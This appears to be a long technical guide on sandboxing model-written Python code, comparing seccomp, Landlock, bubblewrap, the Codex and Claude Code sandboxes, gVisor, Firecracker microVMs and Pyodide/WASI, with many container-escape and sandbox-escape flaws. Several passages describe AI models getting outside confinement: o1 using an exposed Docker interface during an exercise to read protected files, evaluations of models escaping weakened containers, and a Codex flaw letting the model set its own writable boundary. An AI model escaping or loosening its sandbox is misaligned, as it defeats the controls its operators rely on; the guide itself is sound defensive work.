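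The `socket` call takes the socket type as a plain number, so Docker's filter could refuse AF_ALG there. But 32-bit programs, and 64-bit programs that switch into 32-bit mode, can also create sockets through an older call, `socketcall`, which takes a pointer to its arguments that the filter can't follow. Docker version 29.4.2 therefore blocked `socketcall` completely, and many 32-bit programs in containers lost their network connections. Version 29.4.3 allowed the call again and moved the rule to AppArmor and SELinux, two Linux security systems that check the request when the kernel creates the socket, whichever call the program used. On hosts with neither system active, the `socketcall` route stayed open until someone updated the kernel.

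Cormack had already withdrawn an earlier Docker rule for this reason in *Revert "Block obsolete socket families in the default seccomp profile"*, and suggested that anyone who wanted such a rule should block all 32-bit calls. Docker cannot block these calls for everyone, but the sales-file service can because its copies of Python and pandas are 64-bit. Docker's documentation still lists `socketcall` as denied, which does not match the change in 29.4.3, so a team that needs to know whether it is blocked should read the profile that comes with its version.

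A filter is also weak where one permitted call does many things. `write` can add a line to the summary or send data over a connection, depending on what the process has open. If the launcher leaves its database connection open when it starts the script, the script can use that connection without making a call to open one. If a filter permits io_uring, a process can place requests to open or read files in a queue that it shares with the kernel. The filter checks the calls that manage the queue but not the requests in it.

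### Landlock

*Landlock*, added in Linux 5.13 in 2021, covers some of what seccomp cannot by attaching rules to files and folders. A program can use it without administrator rights. The program sets the no-new-privileges flag, lists the kinds of access it wants to control, such as reading, writing and deleting, and names the folders where each remains allowed, then applies these rules to itself. From then on, the kernel refuses those kinds of access everywhere else, for that program and anything it starts. The program can add stricter rules later but cannot relax the ones it has.

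The kernel checks a Landlock rule after it has worked out which file a path really leads to. On Linux, it can therefore enforce the kind of rule that would have prevented the Claude Code deletions. (Those happened on Windows, which has no Landlock.)

Landlock leaves the rest of the system visible. A program under its rules can still find out that a forbidden file exists and how large it is, and can keep using any file it opened before the rules took effect. Since Linux 6.7, Landlock can also limit TCP connections by port number, but not by address. It doesn't limit memory or processor time.

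### bubblewrap and nsjail

Developers who want these restrictions without Docker's images and background service can use a smaller tool. *bubblewrap* starts one command in new namespaces with an empty root filesystem and adds only the files and folders named on its command line. For the sales-file script, those would be Python's installation and the sales file, both read-only, and a writable folder for the summary. bubblewrap sets the no-new-privileges flag and can load a seccomp filter that the developer supplies. It doesn't set cgroup limits, so something else has to limit memory and processor time. *nsjail*, which developers at Google wrote, works similarly but can also set cgroup and time limits, and it accepts seccomp rules written in a readable policy language. It suits a server that runs many short jobs, such as solutions to programming exercises.

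Ordinary users can run bubblewrap because they can create a user namespace and gain enough privileges inside it to set up the other namespaces. The same feature exposes more of the kernel to every program on the machine, so some distributions restrict it. OpenAI's *Sandbox* warns that on Ubuntu 24.04 bubblewrap may fail until the user loads an AppArmor profile that exempts it. It also describes a setting that lifts the restriction for every program, but recommends the profile. Docker's default filter causes a similar conflict when users try to run bubblewrap inside a container.

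### The local sandboxes of Codex and Claude Code

OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both run commands on the developer's own computer, and on Linux both now use bubblewrap. OpenAI explains that the operating system starts each Codex command with reduced rights, and every process the command starts has the same limits. The limits therefore apply to any Python script the model writes and runs, whatever the script imports.

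Codex changed its Linux sandbox design in 2026. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) describes the earlier design, which used Landlock for files and seccomp to block the network. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex moved to bubblewrap in version 0.115, still adds seccomp by default, and keeps Landlock as a fallback. *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) states that Codex uses this fallback on kernels older than 5.13 or where bubblewrap is unavailable. But kernels older than 5.13 do not have Landlock, so the fallback can only work on newer systems that lack bubblewrap.

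| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Default state | On | Off until the user enables it |
| Commands may write to | The project folder and temporary folders | The project folder and a temporary folder |
| Network | Off | Through a proxy, which asks about each new domain |
| Protected inside the project | Git's own folder, Codex's settings | Git's hooks and configuration, Claude Code's settings, shell start-up files |

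Both tools protect some files inside the project, because a sandboxed command could otherwise write code that later runs outside the sandbox. For example, Git, a version-control program, runs scripts called hooks from its own folder. If a sandboxed command could write a hook, the hook could run with the developer's full rights when the developer next used Git outside the sandbox.

Claude Code's sandbox leaves more open by default. According to Anthropic's documentation, sandboxed commands can read almost the entire computer, including credential files, unless the user blocks access. The sandbox also covers only shell commands. Claude's tools for reading and editing files run outside it under separate permission rules, as do hooks and the local servers that give Claude extra tools.

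It runs a command in a network namespace with no outside connection and routes the command's requests to a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks the domain. An optional seccomp filter blocks Unix sockets. Without it, a command might reach a local service such as Docker, whose socket effectively gives control of the host. The filter can detect that a program is requesting a Unix socket but not which one it will connect to, because the path is passed through a pointer that the filter can't follow. On Linux, the user therefore has to block all Unix sockets or allow all of them.

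If bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox by default. A setting called `failIfUnavailable` makes it stop instead. Claude can also ask to retry a failed command outside the sandbox. The user usually has to approve this, but if an existing rule already allows the command, the retry runs without a prompt. Anyone who relies on the sandbox against hostile code should turn off these retries and require the sandbox at start-up.

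Running Claude Code or Codex inside a container often means weakening the tool's own sandbox. Claude Code has a setting for this, which Anthropic says considerably reduces security and should be used only where the container already provides isolation. OpenAI suggests turning off the Codex sandbox inside such a container, but warns that a malicious project could then take anything in the container, including the user's Codex credentials. *Inside the Codex Sandbox* (Vaughan, 2026) lists a separate mode for automated build systems, in which Codex enforces no restrictions itself and relies on the outer container or microVM.

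A kernel boundary can fail even when the kernel enforces its rules correctly, as a flaw that OpenAI fixed in 2025 shows. In Codex versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0, the model could choose the folder in which a command would run. NVD's *CVE-2025-59532 Detail* explains that Codex could then treat this folder as the one where writing was allowed, even if it lay outside the project. The model could therefore help set the rule meant to confine its own commands, which could then write wherever the developer's account could. The network block still worked because it did not depend on the folder.

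Version 0.39.0 bases the boundary on the folder where the user started the session, after resolving it to its real location. Rashidi's survey found that every enforcement mechanism it reviewed depends on an honest policy author, and in this case part of the policy came from the model. The reporting service would repeat the mistake if it took the output folder from the model's reply and then had the container runtime make that folder writable.

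## Container escapes, gVisor and microVMs

The sales-file script could reach the host even if the reporting service applied every restriction Linux offers and set each one correctly. Containers share the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw can expose the whole machine. The container runtime, which is runc for Docker and many Kubernetes clusters, also has high privileges while it sets up a container. A bug in runc may let the container start with access it should not have.

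Code *escapes* a container when it reads, changes or runs something on the host that the container was supposed to keep out of its reach. Wrong settings, flaws in the container runtime and flaws in the kernel can all allow this, and each needs a different fix.

### Wrong settings

Docker Desktop, the version of Docker for Windows and Mac, used to let any container reach Docker's control interface without logging in, and reach the host through that interface. Docker had assumed that only trusted programs would contact the interface over Docker's internal network. It fixed this in version 4.44.3, in August 2025 (CVE-2025-9074).

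More often, whoever runs the containers makes the mistake, and no update will fix it. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) cites a case reported by OpenAI in 2024. During a hacking exercise, OpenAI's o1 model found Docker's control interface left exposed on the evaluation host and used it to read protected files. Marchand and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested whether models could escape from 18 deliberately weakened container set-ups. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has since saturated the public tasks.

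A short review of the sales-file service's settings can prevent the worst of these mistakes. The container should not run in Docker's "privileged" mode, which restores nearly all the administrator's powers, or have access to Docker's socket or to any host folder it does not need.

### Flaws in runc

CVE-2024-21626, fixed in runc 1.1.12 in January 2024, is the best-known older example. As Rashidi explains, runc passed the new container a reference to a folder on the host. The developers had assumed that runc closed all such references before the container's program started. Version 1.1.12 closes them and checks that the program starts in a folder inside the container.

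On 5 November 2025, *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025) disclosed three more flaws that could each lead to a full escape. In all three, runc used a file during set-up without fully checking that it was the intended one, so someone who controlled the container's contents could have substituted another. The developers had known for years that such attacks were possible and had discussed them at conferences as future work. An earlier fix checked that runc was writing to a genuine kernel file, but not that it was the right one.

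The new repair took more than 20 patches, and the developers audited every place where runc writes to a file. On a busy server, the first version of the repair could mistake normal activity for an attack and refuse to start a container. Sarai put the worst failure rate at around 3%, under a deliberately heavy load on his laptop, and added more retries before the public release. Versions 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3 contain the fixes.

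These flaws matter less to the sales-file service than their severity suggests. To exploit them, an attacker needs to start a container with mount settings of their choosing, for example by supplying the image. The company builds its own image and chooses its own mounts, and runc has finished setting up the container before the model's script runs. A coding agent that builds images from projects it downloads is more exposed, because a Dockerfile, the recipe for an image, can also specify mounts.

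Attacks on two of the three flaws also fail if the container uses a user namespace that excludes the host's administrator, or if its program runs under an ordinary account. For the third, Sarai recommends running runc itself without administrator rights, since neither AppArmor nor SELinux stops the full attack. The developers of LXC, another container system, do not count such escapes as security flaws when a container has no user namespace, because they already consider that setup insecure.

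*CVE-2026-41579* (Sarai, 2026) describes a much milder problem from June 2026. runc treated one of the standard folders in an image as a real folder even if it was a link, so a malicious image could make runc create a few predetermined links on the host or delete a file with one particular name. Docker users were safe because Docker covers that part of the image with its own read-only layer, but two alternatives, Podman and containerd, don't. runc's developers rated the flaw 3.3 out of 10 and fixed it in versions 1.3.6, 1.4.3 and 1.5.0-rc.3.

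### Flaws in the shared kernel

Copy Fail, the kernel flaw that led Docker to change its seccomp profile in 2026, was a greater danger to a service like this one because exploiting it required no special image and no administrator rights inside the container. The University of Toronto's *"Copy Fail" Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) traces it to a 2017 version of Linux. Researchers found it nearly nine years later using AI-assisted analysis.

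Administrators had very little time to respond after the vulnerability's disclosure on 29 April. UCLA's *linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability copy fail* (2026) relayed reports of attacks the next day, and Microsoft's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) warned of a working exploit on 1 May. UCLA adds that examining the disk afterwards may reveal nothing, because the attack changes only the in-memory copies of files.

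AWS soon published bulletins on related flaws, with *"Dirty Frag" and other issues in Amazon Linux kernels* (2026) appearing on 7 May and a bulletin on the Fragnesia flaw (2026) on 13 May. AWS (2026) promised updated system images for its container services by 19 May, twelve days after the first bulletin. Until those images arrived, even a customer who installed every update on the day it came out would have run containers on a vulnerable kernel.

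Some kernel flaws are less useful to an attacker. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* describes one that the security company XBOW found with an AI system and the kernel's developers patched in July 2026. To exploit it, a program needs the Linux capability for administering networks, which Docker removes by default. The article also repeats a count of 5,976 kernel vulnerabilities published so far that year. That figure overstates the danger, because the kernel's developers give a CVE number to almost any bug fix that might affect security, including fixes to drivers that a server never loads.

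### How gVisor handles a system call

gVisor, which Google released in 2018, reduces the amount of host kernel code that a program can reach. It takes the place of runc, so Docker can use it with existing images. Its main part, the *Sentry*, is an ordinary program that does the work of a kernel. When the script opens the sales file, the following happens:

1. Pandas asks to open the file, and the Python process makes a normal system call.
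2. gVisor intercepts the call before the host's kernel carries it out. By default it does this with a seccomp filter, which interrupts the process and passes the request to the Sentry.
3. The Sentry looks for the path among the container's own folders and checks the permissions. It keeps its own record of open files, processes, memory and network connections, as a kernel would.
4. If the Sentry can answer from these records, it does. If it needs something real, such as the contents of the sales file, it makes a system call of its own to the host. A helper process called the Gofer gives it access to the folders that the service has shared.
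5. A second seccomp filter, this time on the Sentry, allows only a few dozen kinds of call to reach the host's kernel.

The main difference between gVisor and a seccomp filter on an ordinary container is that the Sentry doesn't forward the script's calls. A filter passes a permitted call straight to the host's kernel with the script's own arguments, while under gVisor the host's kernel receives only calls that the Sentry makes. The Sentry also has no code for the type of socket involved in Copy Fail, so a request for one fails, however old the host's kernel is.

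Only system calls take this route. The processor runs Python's and NumPy's machine code directly, so adding up a million orders takes about as long as in a normal container.

An attacker who wants to control the host has to take over gVisor's Sentry first, then find a flaw in the host kernel behind one of the system calls the Sentry may still make. Google wrote the Sentry in Go, which prevents most of the memory errors common in C. The Sentry can still contain logic errors, and the host kernel still manages its memory and schedules its work.

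### Firecracker and Kata Containers

A microVM gives the script its own complete Linux kernel. Modern processors can run a virtual machine's code directly and return control to the host when that code tries something only the host may do. KVM, part of the host's Linux kernel, manages this. An ordinary program on the host, the *monitor*, creates each virtual machine and imitates its hardware.

Firecracker is the virtual machine monitor that Amazon wrote for Lambda, its service for running short programs. It uses KVM to create a virtual machine with some memory and one or more virtual processors, loads a Linux kernel into that memory and starts it. This guest kernel boots from a virtual disk that holds Python and pandas. When the script opens a file, the guest kernel handles the call without involving the host. If the guest kernel needs data from the disk, it writes a request to memory it shares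 with Firecracker, which reads the data from a file on the host and copies it into the shared memory.

The code that emulates a virtual machine's devices handles input from a possibly hostile guest, so Amazon included very few devices in Firecracker. The first versions had a disk, a network card, a channel to the host, a serial port and a keyboard controller used only to shut the machine down. QEMU, an older and more general monitor, can emulate dozens of kinds of hardware, many of them obsolete.

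According to AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026), a companion program called the *jailer* isolates each Firecracker process with the usual Linux barriers, as a second line of defence in case someone breaks out of the virtual machine. Containers use the same barriers, including namespaces and seccomp, but here they confine the Firecracker monitor rather than the script.

Firecracker has no shared folders, so the reporting service would have to copy the sales file onto a small virtual disk or send it through the channel to the host, and collect the summary in a similar way. This takes some work, but it prevents anyone from sharing the whole upload folder by accident.

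Kata Containers lets people who already use containers run them inside virtual machines. It accepts a normal container image, starts a virtual machine, and has an agent inside the machine start the container. Kubernetes manages containers in groups called *pods*, and Kata runs all the containers in a pod in one virtual machine. Kata can use Firecracker, QEMU or other virtual machine monitors. With most of them, it shares the container's files through an extra program on the host, which is convenient but gives a hostile guest another program to attack.

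Copy Fail works inside a microVM if the guest's kernel is old enough, but the attacker gains administrator rights only on a machine that holds one script and its data. *not affected by copy fail heres why* makes this argument for E2B, which rents out sandboxes for AI agents and runs each one in its own Firecracker microVM. The reasoning holds despite the company's commercial interest, because the memory that Copy Fail alters belongs only to the guest's kernel.

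### How microVMs failed in 2026

AWS disclosed two flaws in Firecracker in early 2026. The first, disclosed on 23 January, was in the jailer, which could follow a link and overwrite a file on the host. It closely resembles the runc flaws, since the jailer is also a privileged program that sets up the environment for untrusted code. The second, disclosed on 7 April (AWS, 2026), was in a virtual device. Firecracker did not properly handle a guest changing the device's settings after switching it on. An attacker with administrator rights in the guest could use this flaw to crash Firecracker. Running code on the host also required further conditions, such as a custom guest kernel. AWS reported that none of its services were affected.

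SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape* reports that Hyunwoo Kim, a security researcher, found a memory error in KVM code from 2010 that most servers no longer use. Servers run this code mainly when they allow one virtual machine to run inside another, so hardly anyone had reviewed it. Updates are available. A company that runs microVMs inside a rented virtual server relies on this arrangement, so it should ask whether its provider has patched the underlying machine.

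The most serious case came from a bounty in which Vercel (2026), a hosting company, offered a total of up to a million dollars for breaking its sandboxes between 18 August and 1 September. Paulos Yibelo of the firm pwn.ai found a flaw, later named PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999), in the host kernel's networking code rather than in Firecracker or KVM. The kernel checked a packet from the guest, later altered it, and still relied on the first check. The fix makes the kernel drop packets that would cause this. It reached the main version of Linux on 14 October, according to Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape*.

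The researchers read some of the host's memory on Vercel's real servers but achieved a full takeover only on their own machines, according to Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud*. Their setup on those machines also made the attack easier. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* reports that Yibelo ran Firecracker as root and without its jailer, contrary to how production systems should run it. AWS said that EC2, Lambda and Fargate were unaffected, and Cybernews knew of no confirmed attacks.

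PwnEscape shows that a separate guest kernel does not fully isolate the guest from the host's kernel, because the host still has to carry the guest's network traffic, and any code that does so is open to attack. The sales-file script needs no network, so it can run in a microVM without a virtual network card. Such a microVM sends no packets to the host, so code inside it could not have exploited this flaw.

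### Speed, memory and Python packages

Recent measurements comparing all these designs are hard to find. Rashidi notes that researchers test isolation systems against attackers but almost never compare them with one another on a shared benchmark. The best-documented figures are several years old and come from separate projects with different workloads.

*The True Cost of Containing* (Young et al., 2019) found that simple system calls took at least 2.2 times as long in gVisor as in an ordinary container. Reading small files took 11 times as long, and opening and closing files in a folder outside the Sentry took 216 times as long. Slow file opening particularly delays the start of Python scripts, since importing pandas means finding and opening hundreds of small files. Putting Python's modules in the Sentry's in-memory filesystem halved import times. In 2023, gVisor's developers replaced its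 default method of intercepting system calls and shortened the process for opening files, so these ratios are probably too high today.

gVisor slows whole applications much less than it slows individual system calls. Ant Group, a Chinese payments company that helps to develop gVisor, reported in 2021 that 70% of its applications lost less than 1% of their performance under it, and another 25% lost less than 3%. Ant had tuned gVisor for its own workloads, and a script that mostly opens files will slow down more.

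Firecracker's published specification allows at most 125 milliseconds from the command to start a microVM with one processor and 128 MB of memory to the start of its first program. *Firecracker* (Agache et al., 2020) reports that, excluding the guest kernel and everything that runs on it, each microVM needs about 3 MB of extra memory, compared with 13 MB for Cloud Hypervisor, a similar monitor, and 131 MB for QEMU. System calls take about as long as on an ordinary machine because the guest kernel handles them inside the virtual machine. Disk access was slow, at around 13,000 small reads per second on hardware capable of more than 340,000.

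Importing pandas can take longer than booting the microVM. A service can avoid both delays by taking a *snapshot*, a saved copy of a running virtual machine, after the import and starting each script from that copy. DeltaBox, one of the systems in Rashidi's survey, saves and restores an agent's state in under ten milliseconds by recording only what has changed. However, all virtual machines started from the same snapshot begin with the same memory, including the state of Python's random number generator, so two customers could receive the same "random" sample unless the service reseeds the generator each time.

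| | Ordinary container | gVisor | Firecracker | Kata Containers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | No kernel to boot | Starts the Sentry; no kernel to boot | Up to 125 ms before the first program | Boots a guest kernel, then starts the container |
| Extra memory | Very little | The Sentry and the Gofer | About 3 MB plus the guest's kernel | 130 to 160 MB set aside per pod in Kata's Kubernetes settings |
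| System calls | Normal speed | At least 2.2 times slower in 2019 | Close to normal, with slower disk access | Close to normal; file access depends on the sharing method |
| Python packages | Anything that runs on Linux | Most packages; a few need calls that the Sentry lacks | Anything the guest's kernel supports | Anything the guest's kernel supports |
| What an attacker would target | The host's kernel and runc | The Sentry, then the calls it may make | KVM, the virtual devices and the host code behind them | The same, plus the file-sharing program |

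Pandas and NumPy run in all four, but packages that use a GPU are harder to run. gVisor supports only certain NVIDIA drivers. Firecracker's designers left out GPU support to keep the device list short, so people who need a GPU in a virtual machine usually choose Kata with QEMU.

The choice may also depend on the servers a company already has. Firecracker and Kata need access to the processor's virtualization features, which many rented virtual servers do not offer, but gVisor works without these features.

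### What hosted services use

Companies that sell code execution to many customers mostly document stronger isolation than an ordinary container provides. Vercel runs each sandbox in a Firecracker microVM, with the customer's code in a Linux container inside it, and states that the microVM, not the container, is the security boundary. E2B also uses Firecracker. According to the companies' 2025 documentation, Amazon's AgentCore runtime gave each user session a separate microVM, Microsoft's Azure Container Apps ran code sessions in Hyper-V virtual machines, and Modal used gVisor.

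Model developers publish less detail about how they isolate code. In 2025, OpenAI's documentation for its Code Interpreter tool called the environment a container, which it defined as a sandboxed virtual machine. Anthropic's documentation described a container with no internet access but did not name the technology used to isolate it. A customer with strict isolation requirements would have to ask either company what it means by "container".

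Marchand and colleagues observe that many open-source agents and tools for a developer's own computer instead rely on standard Docker containers, for speed and compatibility.

### Whether a container can ever be enough

Depthfirst, a company that sells AI-based security analysis, has argued that ["containers are no longer a security boundary"](Cybernews).

The argument is strong for a server with many customers. One unpatched flaw in the kernel exposes all of them, and in spring 2026 new flaws arrived faster than some providers could ship updates. Finding flaws has also become cheap. According to Clubic, Yibelo's team found PwnEscape in three days with less than $700 of model use, with people directing the search and checking the results. But PwnEscape was a way out of a microVM, so the low cost applies to microVMs as much as to containers. A microVM leaves an attacker less code to search,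 but it also needs prompt updates.

A container alone is sometimes enough. Suppose an analyst rents a virtual server for an afternoon, copies one dataset to it, lets a model write and run Python there in a container, and deletes the server in the evening. A script that escaped the container would gain access only to the same dataset and an otherwise empty machine. The container still protects the server from ordinary mistakes, such as a script deleting the wrong folder, because they don't involve exploiting the kernel. If a script did escape, the virtual machine would still separate it from the provider's other customers.

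This case depends on the host having no secrets, which is stricter than keeping them out of the container. A developer's laptop usually doesn't meet that condition, even with a single user and no secrets in the container, because an escape would expose saved passwords, private keys and everything else in the home folder. A rented server doesn't meet it either if it can request credentials for the company's cloud account.

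The sales-file service has many customers and a database password on the same server, so an ordinary container is not enough. Where its servers support virtualization, it could run each script in a Firecracker microVM with the jailer enabled and no network card, then delete the microVM. To start fewer microVMs, it could keep one per customer and run that customer's scripts in containers inside it, so that a script that escaped its container would reach only that customer's data. On servers without virtualization, gVisor is the practical choice, and the company could keep its existing container image.

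## Python compiled to WebAssembly

A developer can isolate Python by compiling its interpreter to WebAssembly, a format that has no instruction for making a system call. The program can then affect anything outside itself only by calling functions that the host program supplies. Containers, gVisor and microVMs instead let Python run as ordinary machine code and limit what the surrounding process or virtual machine can do.

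### A module and its memory

WebAssembly is a bytecode, a set of simple instructions that a *runtime* translates into machine code or carries out one by one. Compilers can produce it from C, Rust and other languages. Its designers wanted programs to run fast in web pages, but runtimes such as Wasmtime also run it on servers.

A WebAssembly program is called a *module*. It keeps most of its data in a block of *linear memory*, and pointers in the original C code become positions in that block. Wasmtime's *Security* explains that every access must stay inside the block. An access outside it causes a *trap*, which stops the program. The runtime stores return addresses outside linear memory, so an attacker cannot take control by overwriting them, a classic attack on C programs.

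The module also lists its *imports*, the functions it needs from outside, and the embedding program controls what to supply. If that program supplies only a function that adds a line to a log, the module can calculate and write to the log but cannot open a file.

The memory check ensures only that each access stays within the module's block of memory. WebAssembly's *Security* notes that data that overruns one object inside the block can still overwrite its neighbour. WebAssembly therefore protects the embedding program's memory, but running Python inside a module does not make a rule written in Python any stronger.

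### CPython inside Pyodide

Pyodide is CPython compiled to WebAssembly, and runs inside a JavaScript environment such as a web browser. *Sandcastles, Not Sandboxes* (Tokarev and Pearl, 2026) explains that the compiler toolchain, Emscripten, also generates JavaScript code that imitates the operating system CPython needs. When the script opens the sales file, CPython calls its C library as usual, but the JavaScript code handles the call using a filesystem that normally exists only in memory. The service has to copy the sales file into that filesystem first, and the host's password file has no path in it.

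WebAssembly makes ctypes less dangerous. A script can use ctypes to read or change only addresses in the module's linear memory, so it cannot alter the embedding program this way. Calls to ordinary compiled C functions also stay inside the module. But Emscripten provides functions that run JavaScript outside the module, and ctypes can call these unless somebody has removed them. Tokarev and Pearl found ctypes available in all seven Pyodide products they tested.

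Pyodide also has an official bridge that lets Python code use JavaScript objects. According to Pyodide's *JavaScript API*, the Python module `js` exposes the JavaScript environment's global objects by default, though the embedding program can substitute a smaller set. In a web page, Python code can use the bridge to draw a chart or respond to a button. On a server, the JavaScript environment is often Node.js, and a script that reaches it through the bridge can open files, start other programs and read environment variables, as Node.js programs normally can.

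### How n8n and Terrarium failed

n8n, the automation platform, used to run the Python steps in its workflows with Pyodide, inside its own Node.js process. Tokarev and Itach (2026), in *N8Scape (Pyodide sandbox escape)*, report that n8n blocked one Python function for running commands, the JavaScript bridge, and one route through JavaScript objects. It did not block ctypes or an internal Pyodide function that could run code without n8n's replacements in force. Either gap let a script run commands with the privileges of the n8n process. Tokarev and Itach reported the flaw in October 2025.

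NVD's *CVE-2025-68668 Detail* lists every n8n version from 1.0.0 up to but not including 2.0.0 as affected and notes that an attacker needed an account with permission to create or change workflows. Many employees may have such an account. If n8n ran in a container, the attacker's commands ran there too, but the container had access to n8n's database. An ordinary user could edit the database to become an administrator and see every credential stored in n8n. Version 2.0.0 made the native task runner the default instead of Pyodide.

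Terrarium, an open-source sandbox from the AI company Cohere, came closer to a sound design. It was intended for data analysis with Python written by users or models, and it ran Pyodide and Node.js inside a Docker container. Its developers also restricted which JavaScript objects Python could reach. CVE-2026-5752 resulted from a mistake in one of the permitted objects, a stand-in for a web page's document object.

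CERT/CC's *Terrarium contains a vulnerability that allows arbitrary code execution* (2026) explains that the developers had created the stand-in as an ordinary JavaScript object. Such objects inherit properties from a common ancestor, and a script could use these properties to reach the functions of Node.js. JavaScript has an object graph much like Python's, and the allowlist of objects failed because one allowed object gave access to the rest of the graph.

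A script that escaped could run commands as root, but only inside the container. It could not reach the host's files without exploiting another flaw. It could still read the container's environment variables and contact databases and internal services on the container's network. A container with no secrets and no network access would have exposed much less to an attacker.

CERT/CC notified Cohere on 19 February 2026 and published its note on 21 April. Cohere fixed the flaw in version 1.0.1, declared that version final and archived the project. CERT/CC says it received no statement from Cohere to publish. Its note advises users to install 1.0.1 or switch to an alternative, but installing 1.0.1 is no longer enough, because Tokarev and Pearl reported in August that it had not closed the ctypes route. That flaw has its own identifier, CVE-2026-61522, and no fix.

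Changing the JavaScript environment can reduce the damage. Deno, an alternative to Node.js, gives a program access to files, the network and other programs only if whoever starts it grants permission. Grist, a spreadsheet product with a similar flaw, moved its Python code from Node.js to Deno. But the benefit depends on which permissions are granted. smolagents also used Deno for an optional WebAssembly executor but gave it permission to start other programs, so a script that escaped could start them too. Hugging Face removed that executor in May 2026.

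Tokarev and Pearl recommend removing ctypes where scripts do not need it and stripping unnecessary Emscripten functions from the compiled interpreter. Only the second measure is practical for the sales-file service, since pandas fails to load without ctypes. They also recommend running Pyodide in a separate process or container with few permissions. On a server, this boundary matters most because it limits the damage from a bridge left open by mistake.

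### Standalone runtimes and WASI

A standalone WebAssembly runtime runs modules without JavaScript. The modules usually reach files and other resources through the WebAssembly System Interface (WASI), a standard set of functions that a runtime can supply. According to WASI's *Introduction*, a module starts with no ambient authority and can do only what the embedding program grants.

Suppose the sales-file script ran on a WASI version of Python. The service would give it access to one folder containing Python's standard library, another containing the sales file, and a third for the summary. When the script opened a path, the runtime would look for it only inside those folders. The script would not receive the environment variable holding the database password unless the service passed it to the module. Newer versions of WASI include network sockets, and the service would have to grant access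 to those too.

Python cannot use much of this yet. According to *PEP 816* (Cannon, 2025), CPython has supported WASI since version 3.11, but every version up to 3.14 targets WASI 0.1, which has no general support for sockets or threads. CPython's developers ran short of time for WASI 0.2 and decided to go straight to 0.3. The first release of 0.3 came out on 11 June 2026, but Cannon expects threads only in 0.3.1, and CPython's socket support is on hold until threads are available.

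Native packages, which contain compiled code, are the larger obstacle. Developers distribute them as *wheels*, files labelled with the platform they were built for. *State of WASI support for CPython* (2026) still lists a label for WASI wheels as future work, so package authors have no standard way to publish a WASI version of pandas on PyPI, Python's public package index. It also lists as future work a tool for building libraries such as zlib, which Python needs to unpack compressed files. Excel workbooks are normally compressed, so even a script that avoids pandas may be unable to read one.

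Pyodide is well ahead on package support and already runs NumPy, pandas and the plotting library matplotlib. *Publishing WASM wheels to PyPI for use with Pyodide* (Willison, 2026) quotes its maintainers as saying they had to build and host more than 300 packages themselves. Now that *PEP 783* has been accepted, package authors can publish Pyodide wheels directly on PyPI. But someone still has to compile each native package for Pyodide, so a package that a script needs may not be available.

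For simple calculations, a smaller interpreter may be enough. *Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM* (Willison, 2026) describes an experiment with MicroPython, a compact version of Python for small devices. The WebAssembly file is 362 KB and runs in Wasmtime, which limits its memory and gives it a fixed amount of "fuel". Executing instructions uses up the fuel, so an endless loop eventually runs out. The program that embeds the interpreter can also let the Python code call chosen functions, such as one that returns the current customer's orders.

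Willison challenged GPT-5.5 to escape, and it had not succeeded when he wrote. That is weak evidence of security, and he recommends the package only to people willing to take a significant risk. However, the design has fewer parts than Pyodide on Node.js and no underlying JavaScript environment. ToolPro, described in *Beyond Static Endpoints* (2026), narrows the interface further by giving model-written programs in WebAssembly only one outside function to call. Every tool request must go through that function, so the service can check them all in one place.

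### What it costs in speed

*WebTigerPython* (2024) reports that a calculation that took 0.14 seconds in ordinary CPython took 0.38 seconds in WebTigerPython, a browser-based editor built on Pyodide. PyodideU, another Pyodide-based editor, took 107 seconds because it repeatedly paused Python to keep the web page responsive. A slowdown of about three times hardly matters to someone adding up a few thousand orders, but careless embedding can make Pyodide too slow to use.

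Programs compiled directly to WebAssembly can lose less speed. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) found that, on Linux, a set of numerical programs ran 23.6% slower in WAMR, a small runtime, than as native code. Memory checks cause some of the slowdown in WebAssembly programs. Wasmtime avoids most explicit checks by leaving unused address space next to the module's memory, so that the processor detects out-of-bounds accesses.

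*Lumos* (Marcelino, Krennmair and colleagues, 2025) compared WebAssembly with containers for short server jobs. WebAssembly images compiled in advance were up to 30 times smaller than container images and cold-started up to 16% faster. When the runtime interpreted the bytecode, warm jobs took 30 to 55 times longer. A Python service should therefore avoid runtimes that interpret WebAssembly, since CPython is itself an interpreter and the delays would multiply. It will also gain less from small images, because it has to include the interpreter and its libraries.

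### Flaws in the runtimes

The memory boundary depends on the runtime translating bytecode correctly. On 9 April 2026, Wasmtime's developers published 12 security advisories, three times their total for 2025. Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) reports that they found 11 of the flaws with tools based on language models. Two were critical because code produced by Wasmtime's compilers could access memory outside the sandbox. Neither affected Cranelift, the compiler most common in production, on Intel and AMD processors.

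One of the critical flaws was in Cranelift's code for ARM processors, even though researchers had mathematically proved Cranelift's translation rules correct. The developers had changed the rules in version 32.0.0 without updating the model used for the proof. Once they updated the model, verification revealed the same error.

A later RustSec advisory, *Filesystem sandbox escape when paths or symlinks contain trailing slashes*, reports that Wasmtime mishandled some paths ending in a slash, which let a module get outside the folders it had been granted. Versions 24.0.13, 36.0.14, 46.0.3 and 47.0.4 fix the flaw. The escape didn't require a memory error, because the runtime has full access to the host's files and must apply the folder restriction correctly on every request.

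Runtimes are also weak at sharing a server fairly. Yu, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Exploiting the Resource Isolation Attack Surface of WebAssembly Containers*, found that a module in Wasmtime or Wasmer, another popular runtime, could use permitted file functions to take nearly all of the host's disk bandwidth. In some respects the runtimes' resource limits were weaker than Docker's. Wasmtime's fuel does not solve this, because it counts the module's instructions and not the work the host does for the module. Running the runtime in a control group helps, although Yu and colleagues also found ways to push work onto other parts of the operating system.

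### Where generated Python fits

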